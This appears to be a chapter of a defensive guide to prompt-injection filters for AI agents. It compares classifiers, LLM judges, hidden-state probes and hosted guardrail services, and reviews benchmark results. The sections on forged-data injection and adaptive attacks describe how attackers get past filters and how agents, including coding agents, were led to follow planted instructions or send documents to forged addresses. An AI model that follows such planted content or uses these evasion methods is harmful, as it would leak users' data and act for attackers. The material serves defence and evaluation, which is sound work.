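### A small classifier: Prompt Guard 2

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following written rules, so it can recognise wordings that nobody listed. Prompt Guard 2 86M is a well-documented example. Meta trained mDeBERTa, a multilingual text-analysis model from Microsoft, to sort text into two classes, benign and malicious. The "86M" refers to the 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) in the main part of the network. The whole model has about 300 million, and most of the others are in the table that converts tokens from many languages into numbers.

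The training data combined ordinary web text, harmless prompts, and known injections and jailbreaks. Meta added synthetic injections and attacks from its own tests of earlier versions. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, Meta added a training penalty for being too confident about harmless examples. This discourages the model from memorising what harmless text looked like in training, and so reduces false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of harmless text. Meta also changed how the model splits text into tokens to make it less sensitive to tricks with spacing.

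For each segment the model produces two numbers, b for benign and m for malicious. The usual way to turn them into a score is

score = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eᵇ),

which is close to 1 when m is much larger than b, and exactly 0.5 when they are equal. Some of Meta's sample code simply picks the label with the larger number, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A developer who copies that code has chosen a threshold, perhaps without realising it.

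Meta defines "malicious" narrowly, as text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, and Prompt Guard 2 should flag such text whether or not it is harmful or likely to succeed. The first version had another label for text that might make a model follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped that label because it found this objective "too broad to be useful".

That is a sensible decision for a detector that receives only text, since a mailbox is full of instructions. But it excludes the hardest attacks. If the planted email merely asks for the tax documents to be sent to a certain address, it doesn't try to override anything, and Prompt Guard 2 is working as designed when it labels the email benign. The classifier has no information about who sent the email, what the employee asked for or which tools the assistant can use.

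Meta acknowledges that attackers may develop ways around the detector and that results vary between applications. It recommends training the detector further on text from the product it will protect. For the email assistant, this would require plenty of real business email, which the vendor may not be allowed to use. A smaller version with 22 million parameters takes about a fifth of the time but performs worse in languages other than English.

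### Scores and thresholds

Wherever the vendor sets the threshold, it trades missed attacks against false alarms. The scores in this table are invented to show how.

| Email | Attack? | Invented score | Flagged at 0.25 | Flagged at 0.50 | Flagged at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch invitation | No | 0.02 | No | No | No |
| Product newsletter | No | 0.04 | No | No | No |
| Delivery notice | No | 0.10 | No | No | No |
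| Planted request that reads like ordinary business | Yes | 0.30 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager's request for the sales figures | No | 0.35 | Yes | No | No |
| Planted note addressed to the assistant | Yes | 0.55 | Yes | Yes | No |
| IT notice that replaces last week's instructions | No | 0.62 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planted note that claims to come from the developer | Yes | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security newsletter that quotes an injection | No | 0.91 | Yes | Yes | No |
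| Planted order to disregard all earlier instructions | Yes | 0.98 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.25, the filter catches all four attacks but also flags three of the six harmless emails. At 0.50, it catches three attacks and flags two harmless emails. At 0.95, it raises no false alarms but catches only the crudest attack. A real inbox contains far more routine emails than ambiguous ones, so real false alarm rates are much lower than these, but raising the threshold still reduces false alarms at the expense of missing more attacks.

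No threshold would catch the disguised request and let the manager's through, because the manager's request has the higher score. To tell them apart, the vendor would need a detector that also considers other information, such as the sender or the task.

A vendor usually decides first what rate of false alarms it can tolerate, such as 1%. It then runs the filter on a large sample of harmless text from its own product, sets the threshold so that the filter flags no more than that share, and measures how many attacks the filter catches. Meta reports Prompt Guard's results as the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

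The right threshold also depends on the action the filter takes. An unnecessary warning delays the employee by a few seconds, while an unnecessary block may keep an important message from them, so a vendor can set a lower threshold for warnings. The vendor can also use two thresholds, blocking inputs with the highest scores and sending those with middle scores to a person or a second detector. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service designed for this. It returns a score for each check and takes no action, leaving the developer to block, retry or ask for human review.

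### Large models as judges

A second language model can check the text for attacks. FINOS calls this an increasingly common technique and describes models specially trained to sort inputs and outputs by risk. Developers can also use a general model with suitable instructions. AWS's *Prompt injection security* mentions an optional prompt for Bedrock agents that has a model check whether the user's input is safe to process. As described, this check doesn't cover content the agent fetches.

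A judge's main advantage is that the developer can give it context. If it receives the employee's request along with the fetched email, it can flag an instruction to send out tax documents, because summarising an inbox doesn't require that. It could pass the instruction to enter a confirmation code, because that serves the task. This works best when the task is specific. If the employee just asks the assistant to deal with the inbox, the judge has very little to compare the email with.

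A judge is also a language model that reads hostile text in the same sequence as its own instructions, so an attacker can write an injection aimed at the judge. This should do less damage than an injection that reaches the assistant, provided the judge has no tools and the surrounding software accepts only a verdict from it. However, a wrong verdict can still let the attacker's text through to the assistant.

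Judges are slower and more expensive than small classifiers, so developers often use them only for doubtful cases. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes the usual layered arrangement, in which a fast filter screens every tool output and a slower check examines only what the fast one flags. Suppose the fast filter takes 0.1 seconds, the judge takes 2 seconds, and the fast filter flags 5% of texts. The average delay is 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.2 seconds, compared with 2 seconds if the judge checked every text. However, the judge never receives an attack that the fast filter misses, so the fast filter needs a low flagging threshold.

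### Detectors that read the model's own activity

When a language model reads a sequence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers call this list the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the hidden state h, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

z = w · h + b.

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), then turns z into a probability. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, a 2026 paper, takes h after the model has read all its input and before it writes any of its reply. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on examples with and without an injection.

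A probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. It also draws on the whole conversation, including the user's request. It scores the text after the model has read it, so strictly speaking it isn't an input filter, but it can still stop the agent before the next tool call. A probe needs access to the model's hidden states, so a vendor that rents a closed model from another company can't install one without that company's help.

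The harder problem is knowing what a probe has learned. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* cites test scores of 0.93 to 0.98 for agent probes that separate attacked from clean examples, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it points out that the two groups in the standard data also differ in other ways. Injections tend to occur at particular stages of a conversation, after the agent has read a particular amount of text. A probe could therefore score well by recognising position, length or formatting, and then miss a planted email of ordinary length.

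Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion from a case study of a model that operates websites. They checked the probe's results against simpler explanations and found that a near-perfect score alone was not evidence that the probe had detected malicious content. They tested only one model on one benchmark and call any wider application a conjecture.

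Different methods of reading a model's activity may measure different things. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods on two open-weight models. Those trained to recognise the presence of an injection generally responded more strongly to injections that failed. Those that measured whether the injection had diverted the model's attention, or confused it about roles, responded more strongly to injections that succeeded. A vendor might prefer the first kind for recording attempts and the second for stopping the agent in time. Performance also depended strongly on the prompt template, so it would be wise to retest a probe after any change to the system prompt.

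### Removing the passage and keeping the rest

Some filters try to find where the suspect passage starts and ends, delete it and pass on the rest. This is less wasteful than blocking the whole email, particularly if the email is a long document that a client has shared and a stranger has edited. The employee still gets a summary, and a false alarm removes only a sentence.

The filter must detect an attack and correctly identify where it starts and ends. Removing too little leaves part of the instruction in place, while removing too much may make the summary leave out something important without any sign of a gap. For example, the security newsletter in the table would lose the passage its readers wanted. A filter that uses a language model to rewrite the text can also introduce errors, and that text may contain instructions addressed to the filter.

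Commercial products usually redact text to protect sensitive data rather than to remove injections. Model Armor, for example, can redact card numbers and other sensitive data, but it blocks the prompt if it detects an injection.

Microsoft's Spotlighting feature converts every third-party document to Base64 without judging whether the text is suspect. The encoding signals to the model that the content deserves less trust than the user's request. Dhouib and colleagues class this as prevention rather than detection. Microsoft warns that the encoding makes documents longer, which can raise costs or exceed size limits, and that the model occasionally mentions the encoding to users, which can confuse them.

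### What "real time" costs

A real-time filter finishes checking text before the model acts on it, so the agent has to wait. Microsoft estimates that its checks add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run. Users are unlikely to notice this in a chatbot that answers one question. But if the email assistant makes ten tool calls, and the vendor checks each call, each result, the employee's request and the final answer, the 22 checks add 1.1 to 2.2 seconds in total.

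Long documents take longer to check. Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2 to classify one full segment on an A100, a data-centre chip. Ten segments would take nearly a second if processed one after another, or not much more than a tenth of a second if the vendor pays for enough hardware to process them together. AWS recommends combining quick fixed checks with model-based ones to limit the delay.

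A vendor could save time by running the model while the filter checks the input, and holding every tool call until the filter returns its result. In the meantime, the assistant could draft its summary but not open or send anything. However, the model would receive the text before the filter finished, which departs from AIUC-1's wording about filtering inputs before they reach the model.

The conflict with streaming is harder to resolve. Most assistants display an answer word by word as the model writes it, and products that filter input usually check this output too. A filter can judge a complete answer better than a fragment, but waiting for one defeats the purpose of streaming. By default, Bedrock Guardrails holds each piece of the answer until it has scanned it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes an asynchronous mode, which sends each piece immediately,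 scans it in the background and blocks any later pieces if it finds a problem. For streamed answers from agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks.

FINOS suggests that software could also withdraw text it has already displayed, but notes that the text would be briefly exposed. That may be acceptable for an insult, but withdrawing the text would be too late to stop a leak through an image, as in EchoLeak. This is a strong reason to use the slower mode for an assistant that can display images or links.

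### Three hosted services

Few vendors build a filter from scratch, because the large cloud companies sell filtering as a service. These services use similar names for their features but differ in what they check by default.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields has one detector for attacks in the user's prompt and another for attacks in documents, including emails and web pages. Microsoft lists the user prompt detector among the defaults for text models, but the developer has to enable the document detector. If the application places documents inside the prompt, it also has to mark where they begin and end.

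Microsoft has a separate checkpoint, called the tool response, for text that an agent fetches. Its documentation still listed this checkpoint as a preview feature. An agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's, and Microsoft gives a missing checkpoint as one reason that harmful content may pass through tools unscanned. On default settings, the email assistant would therefore probably have a check on the employee's request but none for injections in the attacker's email. A guardrail that a developer assigns to the agent completely replaces the model's, so a vendor could lose a protection by adding a guardrail that doesn't include it. Spotlighting is off by default and does not work for agents.

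Model Armor checks the prompts and responses that an application sends to it. The developer creates a template and enables the detector for injection and jailbreaks. The service can extract text from PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, but it does not examine images embedded in them. An administrator can set minimum requirements for every template in a project, which prevents a team from switching the detector off.

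Google recommends first running Model Armor in a mode that only inspects and logs, then switching to the mode that blocks. Even in blocking mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the application or connected service has to act on it. Having blocking turned on in the settings therefore doesn't prove that anything gets blocked.

To use Bedrock Guardrails, a developer attaches a guardrail to the agent, turns on the prompt attack filter and chooses whether to block attacks or only detect them. AWS describes the attacks this filter looks for as user prompts. In its guide to the Strands toolkit, AWS explains that guardrails on the model do not cover data passing between an agent and its tools. The guide shows how to add checks before the model runs, before each tool call and after each tool result.

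That guide's sample code checks tool results under the guardrail's output policies, but AWS's example configuration for prompt attacks sets a filter strength only for input. The check on tool results may well look for hate speech and personal data but not for injection, so anyone who copies the code should test it with an email that contains an injection.

In June 2026 AWS added a way to run the checks outside the agent's program. Tools can sit behind a gateway, a server that every call to them has to pass through, and the gateway can now inspect what goes to each tool and what comes back (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Each agent's developer no longer has to remember to add the checks, and the gateway logs every decision. The gateway covers only the tools that the vendor has connected through it.

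The services also use the same words for opposite settings. "High" is the most permissive setting in Model Armor, where it limits the filter to flagging near-certain detections, but it is the strongest level of filtering in Bedrock Guardrails. An auditor therefore can't tell from the label "High" alone whether a filter is strict or lenient.

The official example is not a reliable guide to a sensible threshold. In March 2026, the sample template in Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* set the injection detector to flag any text with a low, medium or high likelihood of being an attack. By August, Google Cloud had changed the sample to flag only text with a high likelihood. A vendor that copied the sample in March would therefore have a much stricter filter than one that copied it in August.

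## How many attacks do filters catch, and how many false alarms do they raise?

In the most relevant comparison published in 2026, the best injection detector caught 82% of the attacks in one simulated workplace and all of them in another, while flagging almost none of the harmless text. Other detectors, some of them widely downloaded, caught very little at the same rate of false alarms, and several did well on one test and badly on another. These tests used a fixed list of attacks that weren't tailored to the detectors. An attacker who can study the filter and try again should get through more often, so detection rates against such attackers are likely to be lower.

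### What a 1% false alarm rate means

Many of these tests measure detection at a 1% false alarm rate. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on how much of the incoming text is hostile. Suppose a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate inspects a million inputs.

| | 1 input in 10,000 is hostile | 1 input in 100 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs | 100 | 10,000 |
| Attacks flagged | 95 | 9,500 |
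| Attacks missed | 5 | 500 |
| Harmless inputs | 999,900 | 990,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 0.9% | 49% |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns and raises almost the same number of false alarms. But in the first column, a vendor that blocks everything the filter flags would block about 105 harmless inputs for every attack it stops. Few users of an email assistant would put up with that. Showing a warning instead would be less disruptive, but 99 out of 100 warnings would be wrong, and people would soon click through them without reading. Logging the flagged inputs or sending them to a second check would make more sense.

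In the second case, the filter blocks about one harmless input for every attack it stops, which may be acceptable for an agent that can move money. Warnings that are right half the time are also worth reading. However, 500 attacks get past the filter, so the vendor needs other defences more than in the first case.

Nobody has measured well which case is closer to real traffic. Check Point flagged long payloads in nearly 1% of prompts, but some of those were presumably false alarms. Only about one public web page in 124,000 contained a recognisable injection. An assistant that reads ordinary business mail is probably nearer the first case, except while somebody is targeting the company.

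For half the flags to be right in the first case, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one harmless input in 10,500. A rate that low is hard to measure, because even a tester who saw no false alarms would need about 30,000 harmless inputs to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below 0.01%. Most published tests use a few hundred or a few thousand harmless inputs.

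A second check on the flagged inputs would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. With the same error rates, it would leave 90 true alarms and 100 false ones in the first case. In practice, different detectors will often wrongly flag the same text.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's tool results

Many published filter scores come from tests on collections of prompts, but an agent's filter mostly reads tool results, such as records, lists and confirmations. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen downloadable detectors, none of them Liu's own, on tool results from two simulations. AgentDojo simulates a workplace with email, banking, travel and chat, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

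Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model. The results were certain to be harmless because they contained no planted attacks. Liu then planted known attacks, repeated the calls and labeled as injected every result that had changed. The comparison also included BIPIA, an older collection of injections in emails, tables and programming answers.

The table shows seven of the fifteen. The false alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, and the detection columns use the threshold that produced 1% false alarms on that test.

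| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
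| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless results, since the agent then loses information it needs or has to stop. Most tasks involve several results, so the share of blocked tasks is much higher than the share of flagged results.

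PIGuard gave its maximum score to a harmless message confirming that a password had been updated. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A vendor that tested this filter on plain emails would underestimate its false alarm rate, because an assistant receives emails wrapped in field names and punctuation. When Liu removed the field names from one set of AgentDojo results, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

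A detector that raised many false alarms on one agent test generally did so on the other. Detection rates were much less consistent between the two tests. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo, and Prismor and Sheltron roughly swapped places.

Training data seems to explain much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks that were missing from that data, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. This didn't help PIGuard detect them when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. It caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine.

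Horizon-Labs, by contrast, was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu found no overlap between this training data and any of the tests, but searched only for exact copies and may have missed paraphrases. Still, a vendor choosing a filter would benefit from asking what kind of text it was trained on.

Every detector was weak against some kinds of attack. On BIPIA, the hardest attacks to catch told the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector 39%, and the rest at most 20%. These attacks may do little damage, but they resemble the requests for random numbers that many website owners plant for visiting bots.

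### Harmless text with suspicious words

Some false alarms occur because harmless text shares words with attacks. PIGuard's developers built NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts containing such words, to measure this. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that they blamed a shortcut in training. A classifier that sees certain words mostly in attacks learns to react to those words, whatever the sentence means.

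False alarms can increase with the number of suspicious words in a prompt. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a general safety filter called Granite flagged 1.8% of NotInject's prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard, the filter the paper introduces, flagged none. Its makers ran this test themselves, and a filter that never flagged anything would get the same score, so the result means little without a detection rate.

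Shire and Kim tested seven detectors on ordinary test data, then on a harder set of harmless prompts about security from public sources. On the ordinary data they measured F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. One detector scored above 0.98 but flagged about a third of the harmless security prompts.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors and tried every threshold, but none combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false alarm rate of 10% or less on the security prompts. The lowest average false alarm rate they reached was about 23%. Adding attack-like but harmless text to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on examples the researchers had written for the purpose, but most false alarms on the public text remained.

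Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors and warn that the rates are not estimates for normal use. Most employees rarely receive such text, but a company's security staff read it every day, and they are also most likely to decide whether the company keeps the filter.

A detector can also score much worse when harmless text is hard to tell apart from attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a test that mixes attacks with harmless prompts containing attack-like language. LLM Guard, an existing detector, caught none of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and 0.3% of them at 5%. The researchers were comparing it with their own models, so they had some interest in the outcome.

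### Large models as detectors

A vendor might hope that a leading language model could distinguish text that mentions an attack from an actual attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models as detectors on web pages. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, and they also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, for the same task.

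Most of the injections came from real websites that Perplexity's browser agent had visited. Each page with an injection had an otherwise identical copy without it, so a detector could not do well just by relying on differences in topic or layout.

Half the pages contained an injection, so the published accuracy and false alarm rates are enough to estimate detection rates. These are the results for pages in HTML, the code that a browser receives.

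| Detector | Attacks caught (calculated) | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

The strongest models detected nearly all the attacks but also flagged too many ordinary pages, which are full of legitimate instructions such as button labels and help text. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer harmless pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks. All the large models used the same detection prompt, and a better one might have improved the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

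BrowseSafe-Guard did better than any of them and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. But its makers had trained it on other pages from the same collection, which gave it an advantage much like PIGuard's on BIPIA. Its false alarm rate also rose to 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

The way Chen and colleagues selected the injections probably makes every detector look better than it is. A classifier and a list of word patterns picked out candidate pages. Three large models then voted twice each on whether a page contained a real injection. The researchers kept only pages with at least four of the six votes, so the test excluded any attack subtle enough to fool those models.

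Chen and colleagues also had fifteen of the models carry out tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same injection when asked only to look for attacks. This is a good argument for a separate check, because a model that can detect an attack may still follow it while doing another task.

Much smaller models can also perform respectably if they are given the user's request. Liu gave two general models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that request along with each tool result. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in the agent tests, fewer than the best specialised detectors caught. Liu tried only one prompt for these models.

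The software around a guardrail model can also cause attacks to be missed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a test in which the software treated any cut-off answer from the model as a verdict that the input was harmless. Attacks tended to cause such answers, and one guardrail's detection rate fell to 55%.

### What filtering does to the agent's work

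These figures don't measure whether an agent with a filter still finishes its tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Every task requires the agent to follow at least one legitimate instruction it finds along the way, such as entering a code sent by email.

Li and colleagues combined the tasks with attackers' goals to make 560 test cases, and put the injections in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an advertisement on a web page. They tested three filters on twelve models. If a filter flagged a tool result, the agent lost the whole result. They report how the filters affected the agents, but not the filters' detection or false alarm rates.

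| Model | Filter | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 71.7% | 70.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompt Guard 2 | 70.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
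| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PIGuard | 13.3% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ProtectAI | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

In the AgentDyn test, PIGuard and ProtectAI nearly eliminated successful attacks, but mainly by preventing the agent from doing anything. Three AgentDyn researchers also made PIGuard, but its poor result suggests they didn't design the test to favour it.

Prompt Guard 2 did little harm when there was no attack, which suggests that it raised few false alarms. (GPT-4o's apparent improvement with the filter amounts to four tasks and may well be chance.) Under attack, however, the agent completed far fewer tasks, because each correct detection also removed information it needed.

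Prompt Guard 2 did more harm than good with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted more than 99% of the attacks by itself. The filter reduced the attack success rate by 0.2 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack by 29 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models, which have probably been trained on the same well-known wording. A filter might be more useful if it recognises attacks that the model can't resist.

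The filter's effect also depended on the task environment. With GPT-4o mini, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the attack success rate from 41% to zero on the software tasks, but the rate stayed close to 80% on the daily-life tasks.

Dhouib and colleagues, who were testing a rival defence, found a similar pattern with Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. On AgentDojo, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%. Gemma completed 84.5% of its tasks without an attack, whether or not the filter was on, but under attack the filter reduced its completion rate from 64.0% to 42.9%. Much of this loss comes from discarding whole results, so vendors could avoid some of it by removing only the suspect message or passage.

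### Forged data with no command in it

The attacks in these tests all give the agent a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that can work without one. The hostile text instead imitates data that the agent has good reason to trust.

When mail software returns an email, it fills in some fields, such as the sender's address, while the person who wrote the email controls others, such as the body. Punctuation and labels separate the fields. An ordinary program follows exact rules to tell where each field ends, but a language model judges from the general look of the text. An attacker can therefore write a body that the model mistakes for the end of one email and the start of another, apparently from a sender the user trusts.

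Suppose the employee tells the assistant to send the tax documents to the address in the accountant's latest email. The attacker's email contains text that the assistant mistakes for a newer message from the accountant, with a different address. The assistant follows the employee's instruction but sends the documents to the forged address.

Choi and colleagues made such attacks work on several commercial products. On a shopping page, Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity clicked a button the attacker had chosen. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command because they mistook the stranger for a project maintainer. They asked the user for approval first, but their explanations repeated the forged information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

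The researchers compared the new attack with the familiar kind on 96 tasks from AgentDojo, using an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. They tried the 935 instruction injections that come with AgentDojo and added 108 data injections of their own.

| | Instruction injections | Data injections |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 935 | 108 |
| Attack success rate with no added defence | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| Attacks flagged by Prompt Guard 2 | 326 (34.9%) | 0 |

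Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce the success rate of data injections, which was 50.0% with the filter and 49.1% without it. The difference is a single attack, so it is probably chance. The filter flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, since only about two of the 935 succeeded without any filter.

The zero is consistent with Prompt Guard 2's design, since Meta built it to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and data injections contain none. Choi and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind have not been trained to recognise forged data. Such detectors have learned to recognise the wording people usually use in attacks, which is only loosely connected to whether a text will mislead an agent.

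Results from Dhouib and colleagues support this reading. They used InjecAgent, a set of attacks with a plain version and an enhanced version that adds a passage urging the model to disregard its earlier instructions. With Nemotron, an open-weight model, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the success rate of the enhanced attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%, but that of the plain attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%. The attacker's goals were the same in both versions, but without the added passage the filter had little to detect.

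Choi and colleagues tested only one input filter, and their 108 attacks all use the same basic technique, so the result doesn't rule out a detector that could catch forged data. They suggest training classifiers on examples of such data. But false alarms could be a serious problem, because a genuine email thread also has other people's names, addresses and messages in its body.

### Why figures from different tests don't line up

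Prompt Guard 2 appears in most of these tests, and its detection rate ranges from zero to about 70%. Liu measured 69.4% on AgentDojo, while Choi and colleagues measured 34.9% on instruction injections from the same benchmark. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), who make a competing filter, report in *WARD* that Prompt Guard 2 caught 9.4% of the attacks in web pages.

Even the two AgentDojo figures measure different things. Liu chose the threshold that gave 1% false alarms, while Choi and colleagues ran the filter as released. They also used different selections of attacks and converted the tool results to another data format. Each of these choices can change the score, and the published figures don't show by how much.

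The threshold alone can greatly change how many attacks a filter catches. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports tests of several models on 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries. At the default threshold, one small model missed 89% of the attacks. Three larger models caught 96% to 99% at a 1% false alarm rate, but 1% of 150 queries is only one or two, so a single unusual query could have changed the threshold. The attacks came from an online game in which players try to talk their way past a defence, so a high score is evidence about direct injection but provides little evidence about planted emails.

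It also matters who ran the test. BrowseSafe-Guard, LLaDA-Guard and WARD all came first, or joint first, in tests by their own makers. This can happen without cheating, because a maker naturally trains a filter on the kind of text it considers important and then tests it on similar text. Liu's comparison shows how much of a high score can come from that similarity.

A vendor can avoid part of the problem by running candidate filters on its own agent's tool results. Measuring false alarms this way is easy, because it requires only a large sample of harmless results. Detection rates are harder to measure, because they depend on which attacks the tester thought to include.

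## How do filters fare against attackers who adapt?

Filters do much worse when the attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try something else. In the best-known test, automated attackers beat agents with filters in 71% to 94% of scenarios, while a standard attack succeeded in at most 28%. Some newer filters have held up better, but mostly in tests that their makers ran and that allowed few attempts.

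### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks prepared without regard to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Suppose the vendor of the email assistant runs 1,000 known injections through its filter, and the filter catches 950. The vendor can fairly report a 95% detection rate on that list. But if a real attacker's first email doesn't produce the tax documents, the attacker can reword it and send another, and only one version has to work.

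Adaptive tests differ in how much the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets. *MINE* (2026) introduces a filter that removes suspect passages and tests it against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. This test is harder than a standard list of attacks, but the researchers designed the attack in advance and did not revise it after each failure.

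Researchers usually find stronger attacks in one of three ways. In automated search, a program generates many versions of an attack, keeps the most promising and revises them. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model improves by trial and error. OpenAI built a model of this kind to test its browser agent. The third way is to ask people to look for attacks that work.

Static tests can overstate a model's own resistance as well as a filter's. When Chen and colleagues tried the injections from their web pages unchanged on seven agents without filters, the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each injection, for up to 64 attempts in all, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five.

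The gap is not always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On a small open-weight model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. A small gap may only mean that the adaptive attacker was weak.

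### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, two meant for jailbreaks and the rest for prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

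Four of the twelve were filters. The researchers tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace, and gave an automated search up to 800 attempts at each scenario. The results below are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Success of a standard attack | Success of automated search | Median attempts needed | Agent's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
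| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The median leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so it understates the effort for the better filters.

PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. PIGuard's many false alarms on AgentDojo's harmless tool results probably explain both its resistance and the drop in completed tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this much resistance if tuned to an acceptable false alarm rate. Many of the successful texts looked harmless and contained no clear attempt to override the user, so a filter could hardly flag them without also flagging messages like the manager's request for sales figures.

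A later test with different models and a different search program produced a similar ranking. According to *CounterSteer* (2026), adaptive attacks on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b succeeded 67% of the time without a defence, 53% with Prompt Guard 2 and 17% with PIGuard. On Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73%, 67% and 36%. Adaptation added little to the attacks' success against Prompt Guard 2 on gpt-oss-20b, because the wordings that the search started from already succeeded 50% of the time.

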